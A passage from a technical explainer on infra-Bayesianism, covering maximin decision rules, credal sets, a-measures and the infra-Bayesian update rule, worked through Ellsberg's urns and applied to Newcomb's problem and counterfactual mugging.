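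- **Certainty independence:** the agent prefers *f* to *g* exactly when it prefers a mixture of *f* with a constant act to the same mixture of *g* with that act. A constant act yields the same lottery in every state.
- **Uncertainty aversion:** if the agent is indifferent between *f* and *g*, it likes any mixture of them at least as much as either.

An agent satisfies all six axioms exactly when it ranks acts by their lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of priors, for some utility function. Its preferences determine the set uniquely.

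The Bayesian counterpart has a stronger independence axiom, under which mixing both *f* and *g* with any third act, constant or not, leaves the preference between them unchanged. Gilboa and Schmeidler weaken only this axiom, and they add uncertainty aversion to fix the direction of the departure from it. Suppose an agent is indifferent between *f*, the bet on red from Ellsberg's urn II, and *g*, the bet on black. Mixing *f* half and half with *g* gives the coin toss in the table, worth 50, while mixing *g* with itself gives *g*, worth 30. Full independence requires indifference between these two mixtures, so an agent that satisfies it cannot value the hedge. Mixing with a constant act provides no hedge, so the weaker axiom is compatible with valuing hedges.

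The theorem shows that maximin preferences follow from a short list of conditions. It does not show that a rational agent must be averse to uncertainty, and reversing the last axiom yields agents that assume the best case instead. It also does not specify which set of priors an agent should hold. In infra-Bayesianism, the sets come from the agent's hypotheses.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

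For example, the hypothesis "the even bits are 1" doesn't constrain the odd bits. As a credal set, it contains every distribution over infinite bit sequences that gives probability 1 to all the even bits being 1. In some of these distributions the odd bits are fair coin tosses, in others they are all 0, and in others they follow a rule that no program can compute.

Suppose the odd bits are the output of a rival computer a thousand times as powerful as the agent. A Bayesian whose hypotheses are all programs it can run has no correct hypothesis. The partial hypothesis is still true, because its set contains the real distribution. The agent can't describe that distribution, but it doesn't need to, because it reasons only from the constraint. A ticket that pays 1 if bit 100 is 1 has a lower expectation of 1, while a ticket on bit 101 has a lower expectation of 0, whichever value it pays on. If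 the agent scores a point for each correct guess, it can get three quarters of the points on average by guessing 1 on the even bits and tossing a coin on the odd ones, as long as the rival can't foresee the tosses.

In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), Filan asked what an agent would lose by averaging over the set. Kosoy replied that averaging has several problems, starting with a technical one that arises when the space is infinite-dimensional. Even if the average were well defined, using it would mean making an unfounded assumption about the odd bits, just as a uniform prior does about the payout of the casino owner's third arm.

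The set of all distributions is a partial hypothesis that is trivially true in every world, but it guarantees no policy more than the lowest possible reward. To be useful, a partial hypothesis must rule out enough distributions that some policies have better worst cases than others.

When the agent acts, a partial hypothesis assigns a credal set to each action or policy. In a simplified version of Kosoy's traffic-light problem, one road leads from the residential district to the beach, another leads from there to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each hypothesis fixes the average number of leisure trips and the average number of trips on the crossing road, but not how the leisure trips divide. Suppose that both totals are equal and that each light has a 60-second cycle. Kosoy's formula for waiting times then gives the following combined average wait for one leisure driver and one driver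 on the crossing road:

| Green time for the two leisure roads | If all go to the beach | If all go to the cinema |
|---|---|---|
| Beach road 40 seconds, cinema road 20 | 20 seconds | 30 seconds |
| 30 seconds each | 22.5 seconds | 22.5 seconds |

The maximin rule chooses equal green times. A Bayesian who was 90% sure that everyone would go to the beach would give the beach road more green time. The Bayesian would expect a wait of 21 seconds, but the wait would be 30 seconds if everyone went to the cinema.

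A hypothesis can also constrain how one thing depends on another while leaving the second open. In Kosoy's medical example, a doctor sets the doses of several drugs each month for a patient who may have symptoms A, B and C. Studies have established how the chance of A depends on the doses, up to one unknown number that varies between patients. They have done the same for the chance of C, given whether A and B are present. Nobody understands what causes B. Each hypothesis therefore specifies the unknown numbers for this patient and leaves B to Murphy.

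### A prior over partial hypotheses

The doctor does not know the patient's numbers in advance, so there are many partial hypotheses to consider. An infra-Bayesian agent can give them prior weights, just as a Bayesian weights environments. With weights *w*₁, *w*₂ and so on that add up to 1, it chooses the policy π (pi) that maximises

w₁ × (lowest expected reward of π under H₁) + w₂ × (lowest expected reward of π under H₂) + …

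The agent thus maximises a weighted average of worst cases rather than a single worst case over all its hypotheses. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) calls this weighted combination a classical mixture and contrasts it with a Knightian mixture, which merges the sets without weights and takes the worst case over the result.

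The difference can reverse a decision. Suppose one arm of a slot machine pays out 50% of the time, and the agent has two hypotheses about another arm. Under H₁, with weight 0.8, that arm pays out 60% of the time. Under H₂, with weight 0.2, the owner can set its payout rate anywhere between 30% and 70%. The uncertain arm is worth 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.54 under the classical mixture, so the agent pulls it, but only 0.3 under the Knightian mixture, so the agent stays with the known arm.

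Weights also keep a single hopeless hypothesis from making every policy score the same. Suppose the agent gives a weight of 0.05 to the hypothesis that anything might happen, whatever the agent does. If the lowest possible reward is 0, this hypothesis adds 0.05 × 0 to the score of every policy and leaves their ranking unchanged. In a Knightian mixture, the same hypothesis would reduce every score to 0, so the agent would have no reason to prefer any policy. With weights, a hypothesis influences the choice only to the extent that its worst case depends on what the agent does.

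A weighted collection of credal sets is itself a credal set. Its members are all the distributions we can form by taking one member from each set and mixing them with the prior weights. Murphy can pick separately from each set, so the minimum of the weighted sum equals the weighted sum of the minimums. The agent can therefore treat all its beliefs as a single set, which the update rule in the next section revises.

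The weights are better understood as setting how much each hypothesis's worst case counts when the agent chooses a policy. They differ somewhat from a Bayesian's weights because a Bayesian's hypotheses are rival, complete accounts of the world, while partial hypotheses can overlap. For example, if the uncertain arm pays out 60% of the time, H₁ and H₂ are both true. A designer might give simpler hypotheses more weight, as in Solomonoff induction, but neither the maximin rule nor the axioms behind it require this.

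### Older theories that resemble it

Much of this machinery is older than infra-Bayesianism. The statistician Peter Walley set out a theory of lower previsions in a 1991 book. A lower prevision is the highest price an agent will pay for a gamble, such as $30 for either bet on urn II. Walley calls the prices coherent if they meet three conditions: the agent will pay at least a gamble's smallest payoff, the price scales with the stake, and the price of two gambles together is at least the sum of their separate prices. Every coherent lower prevision is the lower expectation of some credal set, so the two theories agree on how to value a single gamble. Infra-Bayesianism adds a theory of learning, with guarantees about how much reward an agent collects over many rounds. As Aryal and colleagues note, it also attaches a constant to each distribution in the set and uses these constants in its update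 rule.

Robust Markov decision processes, which Garud Iyengar and the team of Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui developed in separate papers in 2005, do deal with sequences of actions. In an ordinary Markov decision process, the agent sees the current state, and this state and its action fix the probabilities of the next one. The robust version replaces these probabilities with a set, P(s, a). If an adversary can choose from each set independently, the agent can compute the value V of each state from

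V(s) = max over a of min over p in P(s, a) of [ r(s, a) + γ × (expected V of the next state under p) ]

In a robust Markov decision process, the agent plans with sets it already knows. In infra-Bayesian terms, such a process is one partial hypothesis, while an infra-Bayesian learner may begin with many and has to learn which of them it can rely on. Aryal and colleagues add that robust models usually assume that the environment does not depend on the agent's policy, an assumption that infra-Bayesianism can drop.

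Some agents use a worst-case rule but still assume realizability. Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter proposed one in 2020, in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. Their agent keeps the environments with the highest posterior probability, plans for the worst of them and sometimes defers to a human mentor. The guarantees require the true environment to be in the agent's hypothesis class. The agent is pessimistic in order to avoid traps, whereas infra-Bayesianism uses the worst case to handle environments that match none of the agent's hypotheses.

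### Imprecise probability inside AIXI

Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, arrived at credal sets differently, while studying AIXI, Hutter's ideal agent, which maximises expected reward under a Solomonoff-style mixture of environments. As in Solomonoff's original formula, programs that stop leave some probability missing. This is usually interpreted as the chance that the agent dies, but Wyeth and Hutter argue that it is just as natural to treat it as total ignorance of what comes next.

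On their reading, each defective distribution stands for a credal set. The set contains every proper distribution that gives each event at least as much probability as the defective one does. The missing probability can then go to any continuation of the history. To value a policy, they use the Choquet integral, a generalisation of expected value to probabilities that don't add up. For a reward *f* that is never negative, it is

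the integral over b from 0 to infinity of ν(f ≥ b)

where ν is the defective distribution. Known results in imprecise probability show that this equals the lowest expected value of *f* over the credal set. So the integral, which looks like a technical repair, is the maximin rule's lower expectation.

If rewards are never negative and 0 is a possible reward, the result is exactly AIXI's usual value, because the worst continuation gives a reward of 0 in every round, which has the same value as death. The two interpretations give different values when every possible reward is above 0. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent chooses 1 or 2 in each round and receives that many points, but choosing 2 has an even chance of ending the interaction before the agent receives them. Points in round *t* are weighted by 1/2 to the power *t*, so always choosing 1 is worth 1. If the end means death,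 always choosing 2 is worth 2/3. If it means ignorance, each missing round counts as 1 point, the lowest possible reward, so always choosing 2 is worth 4/3 and becomes the better policy.

The ignorance interpretation also has a computational advantage. For a broad class of utility functions, a program can approximate the Choquet value from below. The value under the death interpretation cannot in general be approximated this way when rewards can be negative.

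However, these credal sets are less expressive than infra-Bayesian hypotheses. Once a program stops, any continuation is allowed, so no single defective distribution of this kind can represent "the even bits are 1 and the odd bits are unknown". Wyeth and Hutter also caution that treating the missing probability as ignorance does not in itself justify assuming the worst about it. They suggest that normalising the probabilities in a philosophically justified way might be better.

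## How the sets are updated after an observation

A Bayesian updates a distribution by removing the outcomes that an observation rules out and rescaling the remaining probabilities. The obvious way to update a credal set is to do this to every distribution in it and keep all the results. However, this rule can make an agent abandon its best plan after an observation that the plan already accounted for.

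### A plan that reverses itself

Ellsberg also described a puzzle with a single urn. One third of the balls are red, and the rest are black or yellow in unknown proportions. The probability *q* of drawing black can be anything from 0 to 2/3, and the probability of drawing yellow is 2/3 − *q*.

Suppose someone draws a ball and announces whether it is yellow. If it is, the agent receives 1 and the game ends. If not, the agent must bet on red or black, and receives 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. Before the draw, it compares two plans:

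| Plan | Red ball | Black ball | Yellow ball | Expected reward | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black if not yellow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| Bet on red if not yellow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 − *q* | 1/3 |

The first plan wins on black and yellow balls, which together make up exactly two thirds of the urn, so Murphy gains nothing by replacing one colour with the other. The second plan does badly if the urn contains no yellow balls. An agent following the maximin rule therefore chooses black.

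The agent then hears that the ball is not yellow. If it conditions every distribution on this, the probability of red becomes (1/3) / (1/3 + *q*), which falls from 1 when *q* is 0 to 1/3 when *q* is 2/3. The probability of black ranges from 0 to 2/3. A bet on red now guarantees 1/3 and a bet on black guarantees nothing, so the agent switches to red.

Economists call this dynamic inconsistency. *Dynamically Consistent Updating of Multiple Prior Beliefs* (Hanany, Klibanoff and Marom, 2011) defines dynamic consistency as the requirement that an agent's updated preferences respect the choices it made in advance for each contingency. In this game, an agent that will switch is guaranteed only 1/3, although it could have guaranteed itself 2/3. If it foresees the switch, it will pay almost 1/3 to cancel the announcement and bet on black without it, whereas a Bayesian playing alone never pays to avoid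 free information.

Conditioning goes wrong because it discards two facts about each distribution. The first is how well the distribution predicted the observation. An urn with *q* = 2/3 was certain to produce a non-yellow ball, while an urn with *q* = 0 had only a one-in-three chance, but after rescaling Murphy can choose either without penalty. The second is how much reward the agent could have expected from the branch that didn't happen. The urn that is worst for a bet on black also has the most yellow balls, and the agent took this into account when it made the plan.

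### A-measures and infradistributions

Infra-Bayesianism keeps both facts by attaching two numbers to each distribution. An a-measure (short for affine measure) is a pair (λμ, b), where μ (mu) is a probability distribution, λ (lambda) is a scale of at least 0, and b is a constant, or offset, also of at least 0. It assigns to any reward function *f* the value

λ × E_μ[f] + b

The scale is the weight the distribution still has, and the offset is the reward from branches that observations have ruled out. The lower expectation of *f* over a set of a-measures is the smallest value that any member assigns to *f*.

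An infradistribution is a closed convex set of a-measures that meets some further conditions. With rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the main conditions are that a reward of 0 in every outcome has a lower expectation of 0, and a reward of 1 in every outcome has a lower expectation of 1. Another, more technical condition prevents problems from scales that grow without limit. A credal set is the special case in which every member has λ = 1 and b = 0.

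Different sets of a-measures can give every reward function the same lower expectation, just as a set of distributions and its convex hull do. The full definition therefore adds every point that cannot lower any of these expectations, so sets that lead to the same choices count as one infradistribution. Some of the added points contain negative probabilities, balanced by a large enough offset. These points are useful in proofs and do not affect decisions.

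An infradistribution can also be described as the function that takes each reward function to its lower expectation. Appel and Kosoy regard the theorem linking the two descriptions as central, because it shows how close infradistributions are to ordinary probability. The function is linear for a single distribution and concave for an infradistribution. This concavity is why tossing a coin to choose between the two bets on Ellsberg's urn II could be worth more than either bet.

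### The update rule

Let L equal 1 on every history compatible with the observation and 0 on every other history. Let *g* be the reward that the agent's plan would have earned on the histories now ruled out. Aryal and colleagues write the first step of the update as

(λμ, b) → ( λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g) )

The first part of the new pair is the old distribution with the ruled-out histories deleted and the probabilities of the rest unchanged. The second part is the old offset plus the expected reward from the deleted histories. This step maps straight lines to straight lines, so it creates no new corners, and a program can carry out the update by tracking only the corners.

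The second step renormalises the result, so that the constant rewards 0 and 1 again have lower expectations of 0 and 1. It subtracts the same amount from every offset and then multiplies every scale and offset by the same positive number. We can write both steps together in terms of the agent's beliefs before the observation. Let V(f) be the lower expectation, at that earlier time, of a plan that earns *f* if L occurs and *g* if it does not. Then

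updated value of f = ( V(f) − V(0) ) / ( V(1) − V(0) )

where V(0) and V(1) are the values if the agent earns nothing, or the maximum, in every branch that remains.

In the urn, a yellow ball would have paid 1, so each distribution receives an offset equal to its probability of yellow:

| *q* | Weight left on red | Weight left on black | Offset | Value of betting on red | Value of betting on black |
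|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 1 | 2/3 |
| 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 2/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

In general, a bet on red scores 1 − *q* and a bet on black scores 2/3. Their worst-case scores are 1/3 and 2/3, the same as before the draw. Renormalising changes nothing because V(0) is already 0 and V(1) is already 1. The agent therefore bets on black, as it had planned.

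### What the other branch would have paid

Suppose instead that a yellow ball pays 0 and the rest of the game is unchanged. Before the draw, the plan to bet on red guarantees 1/3, because one ball in three is red whatever the value of *q*. The plan to bet on black guarantees 0, because there may be no black balls. After the announcement, every offset is 0 and the scores are still 1/3 for red and *q* for black, so red is the better bet both before and after.

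Here V(1) is 1/3, the smallest possible chance of drawing a ball that isn't yellow, so renormalising divides everything by 1/3. The bet on red then has a value of 1 and the bet on black 0. A value of 1 means that the agent's guarantee for the whole game is as high as it would be if it were sure to win once yellow was ruled out, so these values are not probabilities of winning.

Conditioning every distribution also favours red over black in this game, but it fails again if the agent can toss a fair coin to choose the colour. Before the observation, the coin guarantees only 1/6, while red guarantees 1/3. After conditioning, the coin wins half the time for every *q* and red still guarantees only 1/3, so the agent switches from red to the coin. The infra-Bayesian update assigns 1/2 to the coin and 1 to red, so the agent keeps red. The offsets are all 0, so only the scales prevent the switch.

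In an example from Appel and Kosoy, the offsets alone determine the agent's choice. The agent sees the result of a fair coin flip and says "heads" or "tails". In an environment called COPY, it earns 1 if it names the side that came up and 0 otherwise. In REVERSE HEADS, it earns 0.5 after tails whatever it says, but after heads it earns 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads". The agent has Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, and it does not randomise its answers.

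Suppose the coin lands heads. Both environments gave this a probability of one half, so their scales are equal. Saying "heads" earns 1 in COPY and 0 in REVERSE HEADS, and saying "tails" earns the reverse, so the two answers look equally good. The offsets break the tie, and they depend on what the agent would have said if the coin had landed tails. Before renormalising, the values are:

| What the agent would have said after tails | Offset in COPY | Offset in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case for "heads" now | Worst case for "tails" now |
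|---|---|---|---|---|
| "tails" | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| "heads" | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An agent with a sensible plan for the other branch should say "tails". It already has a good expected reward in COPY, so it can focus on protecting itself against REVERSE HEADS. An agent whose plan for the other branch was a mistake should say "heads", because it now needs to protect itself against a low reward in COPY.

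After renormalising in the first case, COPY has an offset of 0.5 and REVERSE HEADS has none. No credal set gives the same lower expectations as this pair. A reply under *Belief functions and decision theory* (2020), a technical post in Appel and Kosoy's sequence, explains that updating does not mean revising each distribution separately. It adds that an agent that starts with a credal set will usually need the more general objects after its first update.

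### Why the original plan survives

Rearranging the update formula gives

V(f) = V(0) + ( V(1) − V(0) ) × (updated value of f)

Neither V(0) nor the difference V(1) − V(0) depends on what the agent does next. If the difference is positive, a continuation with a higher updated value also gave a better plan before the observation, and continuations with equal updated values gave equally good plans. So the agent never has a reason to regret its plan after an update.

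*Belief functions and decision theory* proves this for agents that act over many rounds. The theorem compares two policies that differ only in how they continue after a finite history that both can produce. The agent updates its hypothesis on that history, using its own reward function as *g* and holding fixed the policies' shared behaviour on all other histories. It then ranks the two continuations under the updated hypothesis exactly as it ranked the two complete policies under the original one. The theorem also covers environments that respond to the agent's policy, the subject of the next section.

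The theorem assumes that the agent has finitely many actions and observations in each round, that its policies are deterministic, and that its total reward is bounded. The hypothesis must also satisfy some regularity conditions, including that changes to the policy in the very distant future have little effect on what happens now. The theorem compares only policies that agree on every other history, so it does not imply that the agent's plan for those histories was good. In the second row of the table above, the agent's best answer still gives it a lower guarantee than a sensible plan would have.

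The update must also be possible, which requires V(1) to be greater than V(0). The corresponding condition in Bayesian updating fails only if the observation had a probability of zero, but this one can fail after an unremarkable observation. Suppose a hypothesis places no constraint on the first bit of a sequence, and the agent's plan would earn nothing after a 0. Murphy can ensure that the agent earns nothing by making the first bit 0, whatever the agent would do after a 1. If the first bit is instead 1, both V(0) and V(1) are 0 and the formula divides by zero. This is consistent, since every plan for that branch had the same guarantee, but it leaves an agent with only this hypothesis without guidance when its choices may matter a great deal.

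With a single probability distribution, the rule reduces to Bayes' rule. In that case V(f) is the expected reward from the branches that remain plus the expected reward from those ruled out. The second part is the same in V(f), V(0) and V(1), so it cancels:

updated value of f = E_μ[Lf] / E_μ[L]

This is the ordinary conditional expectation, which doesn't depend on *g*. With several distributions, *g* doesn't cancel, because the worst distribution for V(f) may not be the worst one for V(0) or V(1).

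### How the weights on hypotheses change

An agent that starts with a weighted collection of partial hypotheses must update the weights as well as the hypotheses. Bayes' rule requires each hypothesis to give a single probability for the observation, but a partial hypothesis may give only a range. The infra-Bayesian rule instead multiplies each hypothesis's weight by its own value of V(1) − V(0). *Belief functions and decision theory* proves that updating each hypothesis and reweighting this way gives the same result as updating the whole mixture at once, apart from a final renormalisation.

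The difference V(1) − V(0) measures how much the agent's guaranteed reward still depends on what happens after the observation. For an ordinary distribution, this difference equals the probability of the observation. For a credal set, it depends on *g*. It is the lowest probability that any member gave the observation if the ruled-out branches would have given a reward of 0, and the highest if they would have given a reward of 1.

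Suppose the agent gives equal weight to two hypotheses about the three-colour urn. One is the credal set from before, and the other says that a third of the balls are of each colour. On hearing that the ball is not yellow, the agent revises the weights as follows:

| Reward for a yellow ball | Factor for the credal set | Factor for equal thirds | New weight of the credal set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2/3 | 3/5 |
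| 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

The revised weights are those with which the agent must combine the two updated worst cases to agree with its original plan. They can't measure how well the evidence supports each hypothesis, because the same announcement moves them in opposite directions depending on the prize for yellow. With a prize of 1 for yellow, the bet on black has a value of 2/3 under the credal set and 1/2 under equal thirds, so the mixture gives it 3/5 × 2/3 + 2/5 × 1/2 = 0.6. The bet on red gets 0.4. This matches the order before the announcement, when the plans had guarantees of 2/3 for black and 1/2 for red.

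If nothing the agent can still do affects a hypothesis's worst case, that hypothesis gets a factor of 0 and drops out of the mixture. So the agent can recover from the failure with the unexplained first bit if its choices still affect the worst case under at least one other hypothesis in the mixture.

### Should unrealised rewards affect beliefs?

A prize that the agent can no longer win still affects how it learns. In the urn, if yellow would have paid 1, the distribution with *q* = 2/3 is at least as bad as every other one for any bet the agent could still make, so after the announcement the agent acts as if black were twice as likely as red. If yellow would have paid 0, the distribution with *q* = 0 is at least as bad as the others, and the agent acts as if the ball were certainly red. Many people will find this strange, because the prize for yellow is not evidence about the ball. The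 infra-Bayesian update violates what decision theorists call consequentialism, the principle that a choice should depend only on what can still happen (this is distinct from the ethical theory of the same name).

Defenders can reply that an updated infradistribution is a tool for ranking the remaining choices, not a description of the urn, and that it gives no weight to the possibility that the ball is yellow. An agent asked how likely black is should return to its original credal set, condition every member, and answer "between 0 and 2/3". The prize for yellow does not affect that answer.

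They can also point out that the alternatives have drawbacks. Before the draw, a maximin agent prefers black if yellow pays 1 and red if yellow pays 0, as people typically do in Ellsberg's puzzle. Any rule that ignores the prize for yellow must rank red and black the same way in both games, so it contradicts the plan in at least one of them. A critic who insists on consequentialism therefore has to accept that agents will sometimes abandon their plans, or give up the original preferences. Bayesians give up the preferences and bet in both games on whichever of red and black they think more likely. That is coherent, but it means rejecting maximin altogether. The objection has little force for someone who accepts maximin for choosing plans, since the update only carries out the plan.

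The practical objection is harder to answer. To compute *g*, the agent has to know what it would have done in every branch that an observation rules out, and what it would have earned there. *Belief functions and decision theory* concedes that real agents do not know their whole policy, and calls the requirement a theoretical gold standard. Updating on two observations in turn gives the same result as updating on both at once, so the agent can keep a single offset for each a-measure and discard the individual branches. But it still has to work out how much to add to the offset whenever an observation rules something out, which may take as much planning as the branch it is actually in.

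### How economists restored consistency

Economists were working on this problem long before 2020. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider's 2003 solution keeps the simple rule of conditioning every distribution but restricts when agents may use it. According to *Updating Ambiguity Averse Preferences*, a later paper by Hanany and Klibanoff, Epstein and Schneider required a stronger form of dynamic consistency. To meet it without turning the agent back into an expected-utility maximiser, they had to limit updating to what they called rectangular events.

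A set is rectangular with respect to an announcement if we can combine any probabilities it allows for the announcement with any probabilities it allows for what follows. The set for the three-colour urn is not rectangular with respect to "not yellow". The probability of "not yellow" can be anything from 1/3 to 1, and the probability of black given "not yellow" can be anything from 0 to 2/3, but each value of the first goes with only one value of the second. For example, if "not yellow" is certain, black must have a probability of 2/3.

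We could make the set rectangular by adding all the missing combinations. The enlarged set lets the probability of red range from 1/9 to 1, even though the agent knows that it is exactly 1/3. Because the set now includes an urn in which every ball is red, the plan to bet on black guarantees 0 when yellow pays 1, while the plan to bet on red still guarantees 1/3. The agent therefore chooses red both before and after the announcement. Its choices are consistent, but it has discarded the knowledge that red has probability 1/3, which would have guaranteed it 2/3 from betting on black.

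Rectangular sets suit some problems. If the casino owner resets an arm's payout each morning, and his choice one day doesn't limit his choice the next, the agent loses nothing by treating the days separately. Robust Markov decision processes use the same property when the adversary can choose independently in each state. If every member of a rectangular set gives the observation a positive probability, conditioning each member ranks the remaining choices in the same order as the infra-Bayesian update, so the agent doesn't need to calculate offsets.

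Hanany and Klibanoff (2007), in *Updating preferences with multiple priors*, instead let the update depend on the plan. Their agent keeps only some of the distributions in its set and applies Bayes' rule to those. Which ones it keeps depends on its preferences, the event it has observed and the choices that were open to it. Hanany and Klibanoff describe their rules as the first to reconcile typical behaviour in Ellsberg's puzzles with dynamic consistency for every event that the agent considers possible.

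In the urn with a prize of 1 for yellow, the agent could condition only the distributions in which *q* is at least 1/3. Black would then guarantee 1/2 and red 1/3, so the agent would stick with black. If yellow paid 0, the agent could instead condition only the distributions in which *q* is at most 1/3, and it would stick with red. These are the largest subsets that preserve the plan when the agent can also toss a coin to choose a colour.

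Preserving the best plan is a weaker requirement than preserving the whole ranking of plans. In the first of these games, black is better than a coin toss before the announcement, by 2/3 to 1/2, but afterwards both guarantee 1/2. The infra-Bayesian update keeps black ahead of the coin. Hanany and Klibanoff's method has the advantage of leaving the agent with an ordinary set of distributions after the update, with no scales or offsets. Its dependence on the plan need not make it impractical, since Hanany and colleagues later supplied algorithms that they describe as easy to implement.

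In 1993, Gilboa and Schmeidler published an update rule equivalent to the infra-Bayesian one, as Kosoy acknowledges. They stated it in terms of an agent's rankings of acts, without a-measures. Kosoy does not count the update rule as the theory's main novelty.

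## Problems in which the environment predicts the agent

The infra-Bayesian update takes account of what the agent would have earned if events had gone differently. In some problems, the agent's payoff also depends on what it would have done in those other events, because something in the environment can predict its choices. In a game called counterfactual mugging, for example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. After heads, it asks the agent for $100. After tails, it gives the agent $10,000 if the agent would have paid after heads, and nothing otherwise.

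No environment as defined so far describes the game, because an environment's probabilities depend only on the history. After tails, every agent has the same history, but the probability of receiving $10,000 is 1 for an agent that would have paid and 0 for an agent that would have refused. The observation depends on the agent's policy, including a part the agent never carries out. If all of an agent's hypotheses are environments, none of them is true for every policy the agent could follow, so the problem is non-realizable.

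Kosoy argues more generally on AXRP that an agent's hypotheses can't include a full description of something that predicts it, because the agent could defy any prediction it knew about. Kosoy concludes that prediction problems are a special case of non-realizability, and that infra-Bayesianism can solve them because it can handle worlds too complex to describe.

### Newcomb's problem

In the best-known problem of this kind, a clear box contains 1 and an opaque box contains either 10 or 0. The agent can take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"). Before the agent arrived, a predictor put 10 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would one-box, and otherwise left the box empty.

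| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | 0 |
| Two-box | 11 | 1 |

Causal decision theory rates an action by what the action causes. The predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and the agent can't change that now. If the agent thinks the box is full with probability *q*, one-boxing is worth 10*q* and two-boxing is worth 10*q* + 1. Two-boxing is better by 1 for every *q*, so a causal decision theorist takes both boxes and, if the predictor is perfect, gets 1.

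Evidential decision theory rates an action by the reward the agent should expect given that it takes the action. If the predictor is perfect, one-boxing is conclusive evidence that the box is full, and two-boxing is conclusive evidence that it is empty. One-boxing therefore has a value of 10 and two-boxing a value of 1, so an evidential decision theorist takes one box. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey set out this account of preference in his 1965 book *The Logic of Decision*. In *Decision*, he describes Newcomb problems as those in which people see their acts as mere symptoms of conditions that they would promote or prevent if they could.

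### The Nirvana trick

The maximin rule does not recommend one-boxing by itself. An agent with Knightian uncertainty about the opaque box is guaranteed 0 if it one-boxes and 1 if it two-boxes, so it two-boxes. Appel and Kosoy change this by adding an imaginary outcome called Nirvana:

1. Write a separate, ordinary environment for each policy that the predictor might expect. In one environment, the predictor expects one-boxing and the opaque box is full. In the other, it expects two-boxing and the box is empty.
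2. Add a rule to each environment: if the agent acts against the prediction, it goes to Nirvana and receives a reward that no other outcome can beat.
3. Give the agent Knightian uncertainty about which environment it is in, and apply the maximin rule.

| | Predictor expects one-boxing | Predictor expects two-boxing | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-box | 10 | Nirvana | 10 |
| Two-box | Nirvana | 1 | 1 |

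Murphy minimizes the agent's reward, so he never picks a prediction that the agent will contradict. One-boxing is therefore worth 10 and two-boxing is worth 1, so the agent one-boxes. Each environment in the set responds only to the agent's actions, but Murphy's choice among them makes the set behave like a predictor.

The agent never reaches Nirvana. *Belief functions and decision theory* requires that Murphy can avoid Nirvana under every hypothesis, whatever the agent's policy, so that the agent does not pursue an infinite reward it will never receive. This is one reason the theory uses deterministic policies here. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between one-boxing and two-boxing would contradict either prediction half the time, so Murphy could not keep it out of Nirvana.

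The trick also works for fallible predictors. Suppose the predictor is right with probability α (alpha). Each environment still has a policy built into it, and the contents of the box now match that policy with probability α. The agent goes to Nirvana if it departs from the built-in policy, so Murphy must still choose the policy that the agent really follows. One-boxing is then worth 10α, and two-boxing is worth 1 + 10(1 − α). The two are equal when

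10α = 1 + 10(1 − α), so 20α = 11 and α = 0.55

The agent one-boxes if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time. At 60%, one-boxing is worth 6 and two-boxing is worth 5. An evidential decision theorist switches at the same point, while a causal decision theorist two-boxes no matter how accurate the predictor is.

The reward in Nirvana can be either infinite or the highest ordinary reward in every round from then on. Appel used an infinite reward in 2020 because the finite one may not deter Murphy when the agent has only a tiny chance of contradicting the prediction, or can do so only in the distant future. But an infinite reward complicates the mathematics, and *Belief functions and decision theory* describes the finite version as more elegant.

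The finite version also follows from the update rule in the previous section. Suppose a hypothesis describes complete histories, including the agent's own actions, with rewards between 0 and 1. The agent updates it on the event "I follow this policy" and sets *g*, the reward in the excluded histories, to 1. Each distribution then gains an offset equal to the probability it assigned to the agent departing from the policy, the same amount that a reward of 1 for every contradiction would add. *Proofs theorems 6 8 propositions 2 3*, a technical appendix, gives a step-by-step version in which a hidden state stores a complete history. If the agent's action differs from the next one stored, the agent goes to Nirvana and stays there. Otherwise, it receives the stored observation and play continues.

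### Choosing a policy before the evidence arrives

In counterfactual mugging, causal and evidential decision theory both recommend refusing to pay. Once the coin has landed heads, paying costs $100 and gains nothing, because the $10,000 was available only on tails. But before the toss, an agent that always pays expects 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, compared with $0 for an agent that refuses. Kosoy points out that causal and evidential agents would commit in advance to paying if they could, but their decision theories give them no way to do so on their own.

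Updateless decision theory was designed for such cases. Before observing anything, an updateless agent finds the policy with the highest expected reward. It then follows that policy, so it pays after heads. An infra-Bayesian agent pays too, because its update preserves the ranking of its original plans.

*Belief functions and decision theory* proves that any set of policy-dependent environments can be translated into an infra-Bayesian hypothesis under which the best policies are those with the highest worst-case expected reward over the set. A policy-dependent environment is a rule for the next observation that can depend on the agent's entire policy as well as on the history. If the set has only one member, the agent maximizes expected reward in that environment, exactly as an updateless agent would.

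The theorem requires that changes to the agent's policy in the distant future have little effect on the present. It therefore covers a repeated Newcomb's problem in which the predictor fills the box only if it expects the agent to one-box in each of the next 100 rounds, but not one in which the predictor requires one-boxing forever, because a single lapse, however distant, would then empty the box today. The framework also assumes that agents remember their histories, so it does not yet cover the absent-minded driver, a standard puzzle about a motorist who can't tell whether he has already passed an exit.

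Kosoy says on AXRP that nobody had given updateless decision theory a full mathematical definition before infra-Bayesianism. The theorem gives a precise rule for choosing a policy, but only once the agent has the right hypothesis. Appel admits that assuming the right hypothesis is cheating, in a sense, and that it would be much more interesting to know whether an agent with a broad prior can learn such a problem by facing it repeatedly.

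### Pseudocausality and the transparent boxes

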